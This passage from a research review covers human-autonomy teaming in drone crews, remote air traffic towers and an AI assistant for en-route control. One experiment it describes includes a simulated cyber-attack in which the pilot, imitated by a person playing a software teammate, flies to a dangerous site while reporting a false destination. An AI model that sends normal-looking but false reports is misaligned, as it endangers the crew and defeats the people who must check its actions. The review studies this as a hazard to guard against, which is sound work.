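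Workload had a clearer effect. In each mission, the researchers asked all three members how many targets the crew would have photographed by the end. On the fourth mission, which had nine targets, an average of 1.7 members per crew answered correctly. On the fifth, which had 20, the average was only 0.15. The drop may reflect a harder question rather than lost awareness, because an exact number is harder to predict out of 20 than out of nine, and answers to the other questions did not get worse.

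Because both groups used headsets, these experiments separate the effect of distance from that of the communication medium. Remote operation often changes both. In their 2016 report, Cooke and colleagues compared ten speaking crews with ten typing crews. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. The speaking crews scored higher on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with so few crews the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Across all the crews, shorter delays were associated with better performance. The results on distance are therefore not evidence that a slow or awkward link is harmless.

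### Telling a crew that its pilot is software

Before testing a real software pilot, Cooke and colleagues studied what people expected of one. In 20 crews, a human pilot sat out of sight and communicated by chat. Half the crews believed the pilot was a computer program.

The two groups' mission scores were almost identical (259 and 256). The crews who had been told their pilot was a program liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions to one another (696 against 511), nearly all of them from the navigator and photographer. The researchers thought this might reflect a need to control automation, but the overall difference in suggestions was not significant (p = .45).

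In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, a later overview of the experiments, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) added that these crews planned less and handled each target less efficiently. If so, the label "software" can harm coordination even when the pilot is a person with full command of language. But the deception may not have worked well. When asked afterwards whether they had suspected a human pilot, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers in these crews said yes, although the question itself may have suggested the idea.

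### A good pilot on its own

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the real software pilot using ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and skill. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple simulated teammates, its individual pilot score averaged 889 points, better than the average human pilot's.

Cooke and colleagues then tested the software pilot with human teammates. Ten crews had the software pilot, ten had a novice human pilot and ten had an expert. The expert was an experimenter who followed a script for asking the others for information at the right time. All crews used text chat. Crew members working with the program received templates for their messages, because it had trouble with freely written ones. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later published the comparison as a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic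 Teammate* (2018). The averages below come from the 2016 report.

| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Updates on one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

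The crews with the software pilot scored about as well on the missions as those with a novice, and the difference of 44 points was not significant (p = .178). They were less efficient at the targets, where the three members depend on each other most. Their mission scores also fell between the first and fifth missions, while those of the crews with an expert improved.

The program's mission score is probably too high. In four of its 50 missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. Replacing them is reasonable for a study of teamwork, but anyone deciding whether to use such a pilot would want to include those missions.

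The program's individual score averaged 889 with simulated teammates and 608 with people, though the scores varied very widely. Tests of an agent on its own, or with other software, can therefore be poor predictors of how it will perform in a human crew.

### Why a pilot that only answers is costly

According to Demir and colleagues, the program could communicate and identify its own needs, but it did not identify its teammates' needs in time. Suppose the aircraft is approaching a target at 2,000 feet and the camera needs 3,000. A good human pilot reports the altitude early and asks whether it suits the photographer. If a software pilot does not, the photographer has to notice the problem, type a request in a form the program can process and wait for the aircraft to climb. This takes attention away from the camera, and the aircraft may pass the target in the meantime.

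One member can also gradually change how the others communicate. A navigator who receives few unprompted updates has less reason to send any, and may stop expecting them. Demir and colleagues call this *entrainment* and consider it one of their most important findings.

The two accounts of team cognition explain the drawback of a software teammate differently. On the shared-knowledge account, the people can learn what to expect of the program, but the program can't anticipate what they will do because it has no adequate model of them. On the interaction account, each missing message is itself a gap in the crew's thinking. The crews' messages are consistent with both explanations.

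The 2016 report describes the software pilot's crews as "pulling" information (asking for it) more than "pushing" it (sending it unasked), but Demir and colleagues also state that all-human crews did more of both. The software pilot's crews made only 5.5 enquiries about each other's status on the first mission and 5.8 on the last. The novice pilots' crews made 14.2 on the first and 7.4 on the last, which suggests that they were learning to anticipate each other. The software pilot's crews also repeated more of their requests.

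The experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from poor anticipation, because the program also flew worse than the novices and understood less of what people wrote. Either problem could have slowed the crew. To isolate anticipation, researchers would have to compare two versions of the program that differ only in whether they volunteer information.

Demir and colleagues also measured how often a crew's pattern of messages repeated itself, from 0 per cent (never) to 100 per cent (perfectly). Their example crews scored 52 per cent with the software pilot, 34 per cent with a novice and 47 per cent with the expert. They argue that good crews are *metastable*, meaning neither too rigid nor too erratic. The idea is plausible, but a middle range is easy to pick out after seeing who performed best. In the software pilot's example crew, some of the repetition came from periods when all three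 members were silent.

### When something goes wrong

During the missions, the researchers introduced "roadblocks", such as a target that was not in the plan. The expert's crews had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that the novices' crews had, and about seven times the odds that the software pilot's crews had. The novices' and the software pilot's crews did not differ significantly. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that the crews with the software pilot reorganised their activity less, which would explain why they had trouble with events outside the routine.

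In another experiment, an experimenter imitated the limited software pilot in 20 crews, each of which flew ten missions. Sometimes a display lost information that the crew needed, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a dangerous site while reporting a different destination.

Demir and colleagues illustrate the results with two crews. One communicated more during each of the three kinds of failure and overcame them all. The other dealt with the display failure, but its navigator sent nothing when the pilot malfunctioned, and the crew did not overcome the cyber-attack. In general, crews volunteered more information as they gained experience. The cyber-attack is the most relevant case for AI, because the pilot's messages looked normal but were false. The crew could not rely on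 the pilot to report a problem, so somebody had to compare its messages with the aircraft's actual course.

In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) also used a person to imitate an autonomous teammate, and found that low-performing crews trusted this teammate less than other crews did. Low trust may have made those crews perform worse, or they may have trusted the teammate less because their missions were going badly. More trust is not always better, since a crew that believed everything its pilot wrote during the cyber-attack would have done worst.

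### Remedies: prompting, shared knowledge and disruption

The expert pilot is the best-supported remedy. The expert asked for each piece of information when the crew needed it, which got the others to exchange it on time without separate coordination training. Cooke and colleagues suggest that a software teammate could train crews in the same way. However, the expert was also better at flying the aircraft, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to prompting. The experiment also did not test whether the crews kept their good habits after the expert left.

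Giving every crew member more knowledge was less successful. In an earlier experiment described in the 2004 report, ten crews could discuss the task during breaks and look at each other's displays, while eight could not. The first group learned more about the whole task but did not perform better. The researchers suspected that the crews with less knowledge had compensated by finding better ways to coordinate. This supports Cooke's view of team cognition.

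Practice in working together over a network may help. Cooke and colleagues recruited five experienced teams and found that several learned the task unusually fast. The best included a team that had played a lot of internet video games and a team of the laboratory's own experimenters, who knew how to exploit the scoring. Five teams are too few to separate the effect of practice in coordinating from the effects of talent or familiarity with computers.

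*Perturbation training* disrupts a crew's usual coordination, for example by cutting a communication channel, so that its members have to find another way to coordinate. The 2016 report lists it among the laboratory's methods for training adaptive teams but gives no results. The idea fits the earlier finding that crews with new members adapted better than intact ones. The method still needs a direct test with an AI teammate, since people who learn to work around a silent colleague may not learn to question one that gives false reports.

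Demir and colleagues recommend training people to communicate with agents and training agents in the principles of teamwork. They taught their own participants how to write to the software pilot and believed the crews would have struggled without this. But none of the three experiments compared crews with and without such training.

### One person and four drones

Replacing one member of a crew is different from replacing the whole crew and leaving one supervisor. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), call the second arrangement a "distributed team", but it consisted of one person and four simulated drones. They analysed data from 41 people who had to identify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a safe route for a convoy. The drones found the targets, and the software helped to varying degrees:

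- **Manual:** the person labelled every target.
- **Advice:** the software suggested a label and the person chose one.
- **Consent:** the software filled in a label and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the software labelled and filed the target, and the person could change the label afterwards.

People identified more targets correctly, and reported less stress and workload, with consent and veto than with manual work or advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on these measures. Part of the gain in accuracy is to be expected, because the software labelled about 92 per cent of targets correctly and someone who accepted every label would do well.

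The software mislabelled two targets and missed two in each mission (the manual condition had no software labels). With veto, people corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest missed targets, which is a small-scale example of the out-of-the-loop problem. Consent, which required confirmation, preserved most of the benefit and kept people looking at the targets, so it is the better choice where mistakes are serious. Four people chose the wrong convoy route in the manual condition, none with advice, one with consent and two with veto, but these numbers are too small to rank the conditions.

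Trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The researchers excluded six people, partly because their trust ratings or their use of manual photographs, a sign of distrust, were far from the average. That makes it harder to say how people with very high or very low trust would behave. The missions lasted only five minutes, too short to show what happens when a supervisor gets bored.

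*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a 2024 NASA experiment that tested a software assistant for drone supervisors. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones over a wildfire. In some trials one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others bad weather affected all four. The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a ready-made response, such as returning to base. Pilots could ask it why, and they made the decisions themselves. The researchers had scripted the assistant's warnings in advance.

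The assistant had no significant effect on performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. Average workload was 20.9 with it and 22.4 without, awareness on SART was 27.3 and 27.4, and trust was 4.55 and 4.33 out of 5. The pilots seemed to prefer having it. Such assistants may still be useful. Workload was already low, so there was little to reduce, and the pilots' awareness scores ranged from 15 to 41, which would hide a modest effect in a group of ten. The researchers called the study exploratory. A better test would give each pilot enough work that help might make a difference.

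### What language models leave open

People can write to current language models without a template, which largely removes one of the old software pilot's handicaps. But a model that understands a message won't necessarily anticipate that a photographer will need the altitude in thirty seconds. None of these drone experiments used a language model, so they cannot show whether one would make a crew quieter and more rigid, as the software pilot did.

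In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people classify ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect without AI help. The results will serve as a baseline for later tests of Cognitive Shadow, a machine-learning program that learns from experts' decisions and estimates its own reliability. The program advises a decision-maker instead of taking over a crew member's job, so even a good result would not answer the question about software teammates.

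Researchers could answer that question fairly directly with Cooke's task. They could use the same language model as the pilot in every crew, telling it to reply only when asked in half the crews and to report what its teammates will need next in the other half. They could then introduce a failure that neither group has practised for.

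## One controller, several airports: remote towers

In Cooke's drone experiments, crews whose members sat apart did about as well as crews in one room. Airports have since gone further by moving controllers away from the airfield. In a remote tower, a controller in another town clears aircraft to land and take off using live video from cameras on the airfield instead of the view from a window. Some air traffic organisations now want that controller to look after two or three airports at once. This would cut costs, but the controller would have to avoid confusing several similar airports, a task the drone crews did not have.

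### From a window to a wall of screens

Örnsköldvik in Sweden became the first airport with a remote tower in 2015, with its controllers working in Sundsvall. *From Tower to Center* (Metz, Hagl and Jakobi, 2026) lists later centres in Bodø in Norway, in Leipzig and, most recently, in Braunschweig. The Braunschweig site, called the Lower Saxony centre, serves Braunschweig and Emden. Controllers in Leipzig handle traffic at Saarbrücken, 450 km away (Friedrich, Timmermann and Jakobi, *Active supervision in a Remote Tower Center*). Saudi Arabia has presented a project to run Al-Ula airport from Jeddah.

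At the Lower Saxony centre, each controller faces a 180-degree panorama and can turn it to show any part of the airfield. Other screens show radar, radio channels, weather and runway lighting, along with pictures from an infrared camera and two zoom cameras, which replace binoculars.

Remote towers rely mostly on video. Conventional automation labels aircraft on the screen with their call signs and altitudes, and follows moving objects with a camera. Electronic flight strips, the digital version of the paper slips on which controllers track each flight, can also block a second aircraft from entering an occupied runway. None of the studies below tested AI that advises controllers or decides for them. IFATCA's *Remote Tower Provisional Policy* (2025), a working paper of the international controllers' federation, mentions that vendors are turning to AI to help controllers with several airports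 but names no product.

In a centre that serves several airports, a controller may still handle only one at a time, such as one in the morning and another in the afternoon. The disputed arrangement is *multiple mode*, in which one controller serves two or more airports simultaneously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote in March 2023 that nobody had yet put multiple mode into operation, and IFATCA still described it as under development in April 2025. Regulators are nonetheless preparing for it. *Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2025), from Thailand's aviation authority (CAAT), has a chapter on how many airports to combine and how large they should be.

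### What the tower building used to do

Hutchins found that much of a cockpit's memory was stored in cards and dials. Controllers also rely on the tower for part of their thinking, and they lose some of this support when they work remotely.

The most obvious losses are visual. *Multiple Remote Tower for Single European Sky* (Kearney and Li, 2018) describes live trials in 2016 in which the Irish Aviation Authority controlled two airports from Dublin. The screens squeezed a full circle into a 208-degree arc, and everything looked smaller than it did from the tower. Controllers had trouble seeing aircraft that were small or climbed quickly, and found it harder to judge two aircraft's relative positions. They needed the zoom all the time for trouble spots more than 1.5 km from the cameras. IFATCA points out that a controller in a real tower who can't find a light aircraft can walk across the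 room for a better view.

Remote operation can also make it harder for controllers to notice each other's mistakes. The Irish towers divide the work between an air controller, who handles the runway and the aircraft flying nearby, and a surface controller, who handles taxiing aircraft and vehicles. Each could easily see what the other was doing in the tower, but this was harder in the remote centre, where they had to use the intercom more. The Irish plan foresaw one person doing both jobs at both airports, which would replace four controllers with one and leave no colleague to notice a mistake.

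In a conventional tower, the controller also doesn't have to keep track of which airport they are working. If they write "vehicle on 27" on a notepad, the note is complete, because there is only one runway 27 outside the window. In a remote centre, the same note may be useless because it doesn't identify the airport. Runway numbers come from compass directions, so two airports can easily share them, and taxiways nearly everywhere have names like "alpha" and "bravo". The controller therefore needs a separate mental model of each airport, with its own wind, air pressure, closed taxiways and local rules, and has to match every message to the right one. This is harder when the airports are similar, because messages then give fewer clues about which airport they concern.

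Psychologists call the resulting error *misattribution*, which means remembering a fact correctly but not where it came from. Notes protect against it only if they include the source.

### Hazards remembered at the wrong airport

Meyer and Fricke, in *Investigating the Safety-Relevance of Limited Distinctive Features*, tested whether this happens. Meyer carried out the experiment for the Technical University of Dresden in 2011. Five working controllers each spent 80 minutes controlling simulated versions of Dresden, Dortmund and Münster-Osnabrück airports. The main view showed one airport at a time, and controllers could switch at any time. Each display identified the airport only by a small label in its corner.

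In each session four hazards appeared for one minute each: an animal, severe weather, an aircraft entering the airport's airspace without permission, and a vehicle driving onto the runway as an aircraft was about to land. The controllers noticed 14 of the 20 hazards. When Meyer and Fricke asked afterwards where each had occurred, the controllers named the wrong airport for three. In practice, a controller who stopped traffic at Dortmund because of a vehicle at Dresden would disrupt one airport and leave the other unprotected.

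With so few cases, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 5 and 50 per cent. The question also tested what controllers remembered later, and some may have known the right place at the time. Four of the six missed hazards were the intruding aircraft, which Meyer and Fricke attribute to controllers not watching the edges of the airspace rather than to confusion. The controllers were new to the equipment, and nobody ran the same test with a single airport, so the experiment can't show how many hazards they would have missed anyway. But it does show that experienced controllers can mix up airports. Nobody mixed up call signs, which are different for each aircraft, while airports can share taxiway names.

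### Two airports in a German simulator

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which helped to develop remote towers, studied how two controllers should divide two airports and whether one controller can manage both. In *The Role of Workload for Work Organisation in a Remote Tower Control Center* (Moehlenbrink, Papenfuß and Jakobi, 2011), 12 tower controllers handled simulated traffic at Braunschweig and Erfurt. Each 25-minute run had about 16 aircraft, with traffic increasing towards the end. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5 every two minutes.

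| Arrangement | Position | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller for both airports | Sole controller | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Two controllers sharing both airports | Tower controller (radio) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| | Coordinator | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two controllers with one airport each | Braunschweig | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| | Erfurt | 1.3 | 1.8 |

(One paragraph of the paper swaps the averages for light and heavy traffic, although another has them the right way round. This makes it hard to tell which differences at each traffic level were significant.)

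Giving each controller one airport produced the lowest workload. Having two controllers share both airports reduced workload less, probably because the tower controller still had to follow two sets of traffic and talk to all the pilots. However, only the sharing arrangement kept a second person who knew both airports and could catch a mistake.

The sole controller's rating of 3.5 looks tolerable, since on the usual reading of the scale 3 means comfortably busy and 4 means high. But the second controllers, who watched the sole controller at work, judged 28 of 216 situations impossible for one person to handle and thought another 33 affected safety. They saw a loss of efficiency in 74 and no major problem in 81. The worst of the planned events was two aircraft landing at the same time, one at each airport. Observers rated seven of the 24 such cases as affecting safety and another seven as impossible.

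DLR had designed the scenarios to produce such coincidences, so the 28 per cent of situations in the two worst categories doesn't predict how often they would arise in service. The observers also didn't have to prove that a situation was impossible. The two measures disagree because workload ratings average out over time and can miss a moment when two landings need the controller's attention in the same thirty seconds. Moehlenbrink and colleagues concluded that an acceptable workload does not prove that an arrangement is workable.

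### Fifty live trials at Shannon and Cork

The strongest evidence for multiple mode comes from real traffic. Between June and September 2016, three controllers in Dublin ran 50 live trials with up to 500 aircraft at Shannon and Cork, both more than 100 nautical miles away. They handled ground traffic first, then added aircraft in the air, and finally combined more of the work at a single position. The trials took place at quiet times, and qualified controllers stayed on duty in both local towers as a safeguard.

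No safety incident occurred during the trials, and Kearney and Li concluded that one controller serving both airports was "at least as safe" as the local towers. The trials show that the equipment worked and that one person could handle simultaneous movements at two quiet airports. But they can't show whether the arrangement is as safe as local towers, because incidents are rare in ordinary towers too. Even if each session had a one in 20 chance of an incident, there would be an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in 50 sessions. In more than a dozen of the sessions, one controller never handled both airports.

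Kearney and Li report no negative effect on human performance, but the details in their paper are less favourable. A controller with all four jobs had to use four radio frequencies and listen to two more, which made it easier to miss a call. Vehicles sometimes had to wait at one airport because the controller was busy with the other. This made controllers uncomfortable, and it very rarely happened in the local tower. Under one guideline, the first aircraft was supposed to be steady on the runway before the second came within one nautical mile of touchdown at the other airport, but this was hard to ensure when aircraft approached at different speeds. Kearney and Li also state that their research supports earlier findings that mental effort rises and detection gets worse as controllers take on more airports.

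The Irish Aviation Authority and SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, sponsored the trials, and Peter Kearney was the authority's director of air traffic operations and strategy. The people who judged the concept safe therefore worked for, or with, an organisation that wanted to use it. That is a reason to give more weight to the problems they reported than to their overall verdict, though it doesn't make the incident count wrong.

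*Human Performance Assessment of a Single Air Traffic Controller Conducting Multiple Remote Tower Operations* (Kearney, Li and colleagues, 2020), a later study also funded by the authority, measured controllers' workload. Five controllers gave 30 pairs of NASA-TLX ratings, with one rating in each pair for an ordinary tower and the other for Shannon and Cork together.

| Scale (0 to 100) | Ordinary tower | Two remote airports |
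|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 37.8 | 46.8 |
| Physical demand | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| Time pressure | 33.8 | 74.3 |
| Effort | 35.3 | 84.2 |
| Frustration | 22.0 | 71.2 |
| Own performance | 86.7 | 85.0 |

Thirty ratings from five people are weaker evidence than ratings from 30 people, and the statistical test did not account for this. But effort more than doubled and frustration more than tripled, which is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers also broke down a landing at Shannon and a simultaneous departure from Cork into 51 steps, which the controller had to complete in 262 seconds, or about one every five seconds.

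These results are compatible with the clean safety record. The controllers felt they were performing as well as ever, but they worked much harder to do so. An emergency demands extra effort, and a controller already at 84 out of 100 has little left to give. Kearney and colleagues studied only normal operations and warned that a critical event could overload a lone controller. The evidence so far supports multiple mode for routine work at quiet airports, provided someone else can quickly take over one of the airports.

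### Why controllers at three airports reported little strain

*Impact of Simultaneous Movements on the Perception of Safety, Workload and Task Difficulty* (Hagl, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019) reports a SESAR-funded experiment that seems to contradict all this. In March 2018, six Lithuanian controllers handled three simulated airports. As the number of aircraft moving at once rose from two to five, average workload rose from 1.5 to 2.6 out of 5, still below "comfortably busy". Observers did not consider any situation a threat to safety.

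In the discussion afterwards, however, the same controllers said they would not feel comfortable handling that much traffic at three airports alone in real life. Hagl and colleagues suspected that the controllers had misread the scale or had not wanted to admit to strain in front of the colleague recording their answers. If so, the low ratings are partly a result of the method.

The conditions were also easier than in the 2011 simulation. At least 80 per cent of flights followed instrument flight rules, which make an aircraft's path predictable, compared with half in 2011. The other flights navigated by sight and could approach from various directions. The weather was calm and clear at all three airports, and the displays distinguished the airports more clearly. Any of these differences could explain why observers rated so many situations as dangerous in 2011 and none in 2018.

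### Marking which airport is which

Meyer and Fricke suggested giving each airport its own colours, shapes and fonts, and not combining airports with similar runways and layouts. They also advised grouping traffic so that controllers switch between airports less often, and giving controllers time to settle after each switch.

Later designs adopted the colours. In Hagl and colleagues' simulator, each airport had the same colour on the video panorama and on the flight strips, and when a pilot called, only that airport's colour bar blinked. The blinking is particularly useful because it shows the controller which airport the call concerns as soon as it arrives. The Irish screens also had coloured borders, but the Irish controllers still thought someone could credibly scan Cork while thinking it was Shannon. They did not rate this error among the most serious risks. None of these studies compared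 the same controllers with and without colours, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Labels on the aircraft in the video may help too. In the 2011 simulation, controllers working alone with call signs on the video rated their workload at 2.6, and those without at 3.4. But different teams worked with and without labels, so the difference may come from the teams.

Radio needs similar treatment. If each airport keeps its own frequency, pilots hear only what concerns them, but the controller can transmit on the wrong one. If the frequencies are linked, everybody hears everything, and a pilot approaching one airport may accept a clearance meant for another. SESAR prefers linked frequencies, with the airport's name in every clearance. The name identifies the airport, as the view from the window used to, but saying it adds more talk to a busy channel.

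### A supervisor who moves airports between controllers

When two airports under one controller get busy at once, a remote centre can hand one of them to another controller, which separate towers can't do. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.05-W2-35 Contextual Note V3* makes this flexible allocation central to the remote tower centre. The allocation resembles adaptive automation, except that a person decides when to shift the work and another person receives it.

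Friedrich and colleagues tested a supervisor for this job in late 2021, again with SESAR funding. Fifteen controllers from Lithuania and Poland took turns as supervisor and controller in a simulated centre with 15 airports and six working positions, four of them virtual. The supervisor's software showed opening hours, weather, expected traffic and which controllers were qualified for which airports. It also warned when a controller was likely to have more than eight aircraft moving at once.

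Participants rated how well they could handle each kind of task, from 1 (smooth) to 10 (unsafe). Supervisors gave their ratings as soon as they finished a task, and controllers gave theirs at the end of each run. Supervisors rated 89 per cent of tasks 3 or better, and controllers 79 per cent. Controllers placed 32 of their 296 ratings in the band where the situation was still safe to control but no longer comfortable, while supervisors placed one of 370 there. The gap was largest for moving an airport ahead of an expected rise in traffic, which is the task the supervisor is there to make easier.

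Transferring an airport reduces one controller's workload but gives another controller unfamiliar traffic. IFATCA cites a SESAR webinar in which a human factors specialist noted that workload rose for a few minutes while the receiving controller built up a picture of the traffic, and that the rearranged screens caused a temporary loss of awareness. A supervisor who waits until a controller is overloaded is therefore acting too late. Participants in the study liked having a supervisor but were lukewarm about the transfer procedures, and they did not find that the software helped them prepare for a transfer. The study had no runs without a supervisor, so it can't show whether having one prevents overload.

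The supervisor also needs a controller who is qualified to take over the airport. The simulation assumed that a controller can stay qualified for at most four airports, and the two staffed positions had only Billund and Budapest in common. A centre that wants flexibility has to train controllers so that their qualifications overlap.

### Alerts that say what is wrong

Controllers who watch several screens may hear an alarm before they know what it is about. In *Human-Centred Design for Next Generation of Air Traffic Management systems*, Kearney (2019) tested a simple improvement to a radar system that used the same four beeps for three dangers. The new version replaced the two middle beeps with a spoken word: "conflict" for aircraft getting too close, "altitude" for one flying too low, and "airspace" for one about to enter a restricted area.

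Seventy-seven controllers looked at pictures of a radar screen and marked the aircraft that had set off the alert. Those who heard the beeps took 4.0 seconds on average, and those who heard the words took 2.7. The improvement was greatest for conflicts, where the time fell from 5.2 to 2.6 seconds. Experienced and newer controllers benefited about equally.

This is good evidence that an alert should convey its meaning directly, but the controllers were expecting an alert and had nothing else to do. In a remote tower, the obvious extension would be to speak the airport's name as well ("Cork, runway"), since responding quickly doesn't help a controller who understands the danger but looks at the wrong airport. Any future AI that summarises events at several airports will also have to name the airport for every item.

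### Conversion training at the Lower Saxony centre

Before the Lower Saxony centre opened, DLR and the operator retrained its staff in a copy of the new working position. Eight controllers from Braunschweig and five flight information officers from Emden, who advise pilots but do not give them clearances, had an introduction, four 45-minute simulated sessions and a one-hour exam, which all 13 passed.

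Their own ratings of situation awareness, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose from 4.4 to 5.0 at Braunschweig and from 4.3 to 5.5 at Emden. Neither change was statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such small groups, and the traffic grew more complex over the same period. Metz and colleagues also found that the Emden officers trusted the system more in the exam (5.3 against 3.5). They suggested that this was because the officers have less responsibility and because they had come straight from the academy and had no real tower to compare the system with.

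The exam results suggest that a few days of practice are enough to learn the equipment. But everyone trained for one airport at a time, so the course did not teach them to avoid confusing two airports under pressure, a skill that multiple mode requires.

### Savings and the controllers' objections

Kearney and Li report that more than three quarters of regional airports with under a million passengers a year lose money, and that air traffic control is a major part of their costs. Hagl and colleagues report that controllers at such airports have so little to do that some have fallen asleep on duty. Handling a second airport would keep them busier and might make them more alert.

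The controllers' federation, IFATCA, has opposed multiple mode since 2014. Its policy was that controllers "shall not be required" to serve more than one airport simultaneously. In 2024 its members provisionally dropped that sentence, mainly because they feared it would exclude them from discussions about how to introduce multiple mode, though most still opposed multiple mode itself. A draft recommendation from 2025 largely keeps the federation's position but softens the wording to say that IFATCA "currently does not support" multiple mode because too little is known about its hazards, effects and risks.

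IFATCA's paper lists unresolved problems that match the experiments well: confusion between similar layouts, missed radio calls, mixed traffic, and rushed handovers. It also challenges EASA's 2017 claim that there was already enough information to support safe implementation. IFATCA's technical committee looked for the documents behind this claim and could not find them. The federation has an interest in its members' jobs, as the Irish authority has in lower costs, but its request for evidence is still fair.

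By the federation's April 2026 conference, its task force had replaced the term "remote tower" with "digital air traffic services for aerodromes", according to IFATCA's *DATS* (2026). In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, IFATCA accepted that such services can succeed if states take proper account of human performance, resilience and safety management. The international and European pilots' associations take a stricter position on multiple mode, set out jointly in IFALPA and ECA's *Remote Towers* (2025). According to IFALPA's summary, they reject multiple mode because of unresolved problems with human performance and communication, and warn that the failure of one centre could close both an aircraft's destination and its alternate airport.

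The consultancy Copenhagen Economics concluded in 2019 that remote towers reach their full savings only if controllers serve several airports simultaneously. The Irish estimates suggest that an operator could keep one controller per airport and still get most of the savings. In these estimates, building a £2 million camera mast instead of a £12 million tower saves about £1.33 million a year in construction and upkeep. The remote equipment costs an extra £450,000 a year, leaving roughly £880,000 per airport. Running Shannon and Cork from Dublin with four fewer controllers would save another £400,000 for the two airports together.

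On these figures, an operator could keep a controller for each airport and still get most of the benefit. But the estimate assumes that upkeep costs 10 per cent of the construction price a year. At 3 per cent, the saving on the building would shrink to about £180,000 per airport, and the four controllers' pay would exceed the saving on both buildings. An airport that already has a sound tower would save even less on the building. Operators therefore have the strongest financial reason to accept the extra workload of multiple mode where towers are cheap to maintain or don't need replacing.

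## An AI that builds its own picture of the airspace

*En-route* controllers, who guide aircraft between airports, have never relied on a window view. They work from radar screens and radio, each handling a block of airspace called a sector. None of the remote tower studies tested AI that advises controllers, but a European project called AISA did so for en-route control between June 2020 and November 2022. SESAR funded the project, and the University of Zagreb led its seven members, which included the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the Swiss air traffic organisation Skyguide.

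Most earlier projects had automated single tasks, such as detecting when two aircraft were on course to come too close. AISA's coordinator, Tomislav Radišić, wanted software that followed the whole situation, including whether other automated tools were giving sensible answers, according to *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. The project aimed to distribute situation awareness between a controller and a machine, in the sense of the theory that Salmon applied to the electricity grid.

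### From flight data to an alert

The software takes in each flight's position, heading, altitude, speed and planned route, along with the sector's boundaries and any areas reserved for military use. It stores them in a *knowledge graph*, a database that records facts and the relations between them, such as "flight A *is cleared to* 36,000 feet". This graph resembles the propositional networks that researchers drew for the grid, except that a computer can search it and draw conclusions from it.

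Building such a graph by hand takes a great deal of work. Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues (2022), in *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness*, quote a rule of thumb of "10,000 pairs of hands" and consider the effort prohibitive even if the true number is a tenth of that. They avoided much of this work by converting two existing standards for exchanging aviation data, then added concepts that experts said controllers need.

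Rules based on expert knowledge then perform the monitoring tasks. One rule checks whether an aircraft will reach its required altitude before it leaves the sector. Suppose an aircraft is at 32,000 feet, must leave at 36,000 feet, and is flying at 480 knots, 40 nautical miles from the boundary. It has five minutes to climb 4,000 feet, so it needs to climb at 800 feet a minute. If it is climbing at 600, the software reports that it will not reach the altitude in time. Other rules pick out aircraft that are two minutes from the boundary and ready for the next controller, or that are not flying at their assigned speed.

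Three machine-learning modules add estimates that are hard to produce with written rules: each flight's future path, the complexity of the traffic, and conflicts. En-route aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to pass less than five nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The conflict module, trained on past traffic, estimates how close each pair of aircraft will come and when. A rule then discards pairs that don't matter, such as two aircraft predicted to pass 25 miles apart.

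Schrefl and colleagues chose this mixture because neural networks are hard to explain and purely rule-based systems often can't learn. The mixture also allows rule-based checks on the learned parts. The software compares the conflict module's input with its training data and runs simple plausibility checks on its output.

The project automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks it had listed, meaning that its software could produce each task's output from traffic data, not that it had taken the task over from anyone. The software needed about five seconds to process one picture of the traffic, similar to the time between updates on a controller's screen. But Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* that it did not run in real time and that its parts were not fully integrated.

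Tukarić and colleagues nonetheless gave the system a conditional 5, the top level on a published scale of machine awareness that starts at 0. Level 5 requires a system to distinguish itself from a peer group with goals of its own. They graded generously, counting the exit altitudes agreed with neighbouring air traffic organisations as recognition of such a group and letting the best-performing part of the system represent the whole at each level. The grade was conditional because the software's checks caught only some faulty inputs, and finding that weakness was the more useful result of the exercise.

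### Twenty controllers and pilots who disobeyed

The first experiment collected data on human awareness to compare with the machine's. Twenty licensed en-route controllers completed 120 exercises at Skyguide. They knew the sector but not the simulator, and they worked without the second controller who normally does the planning.

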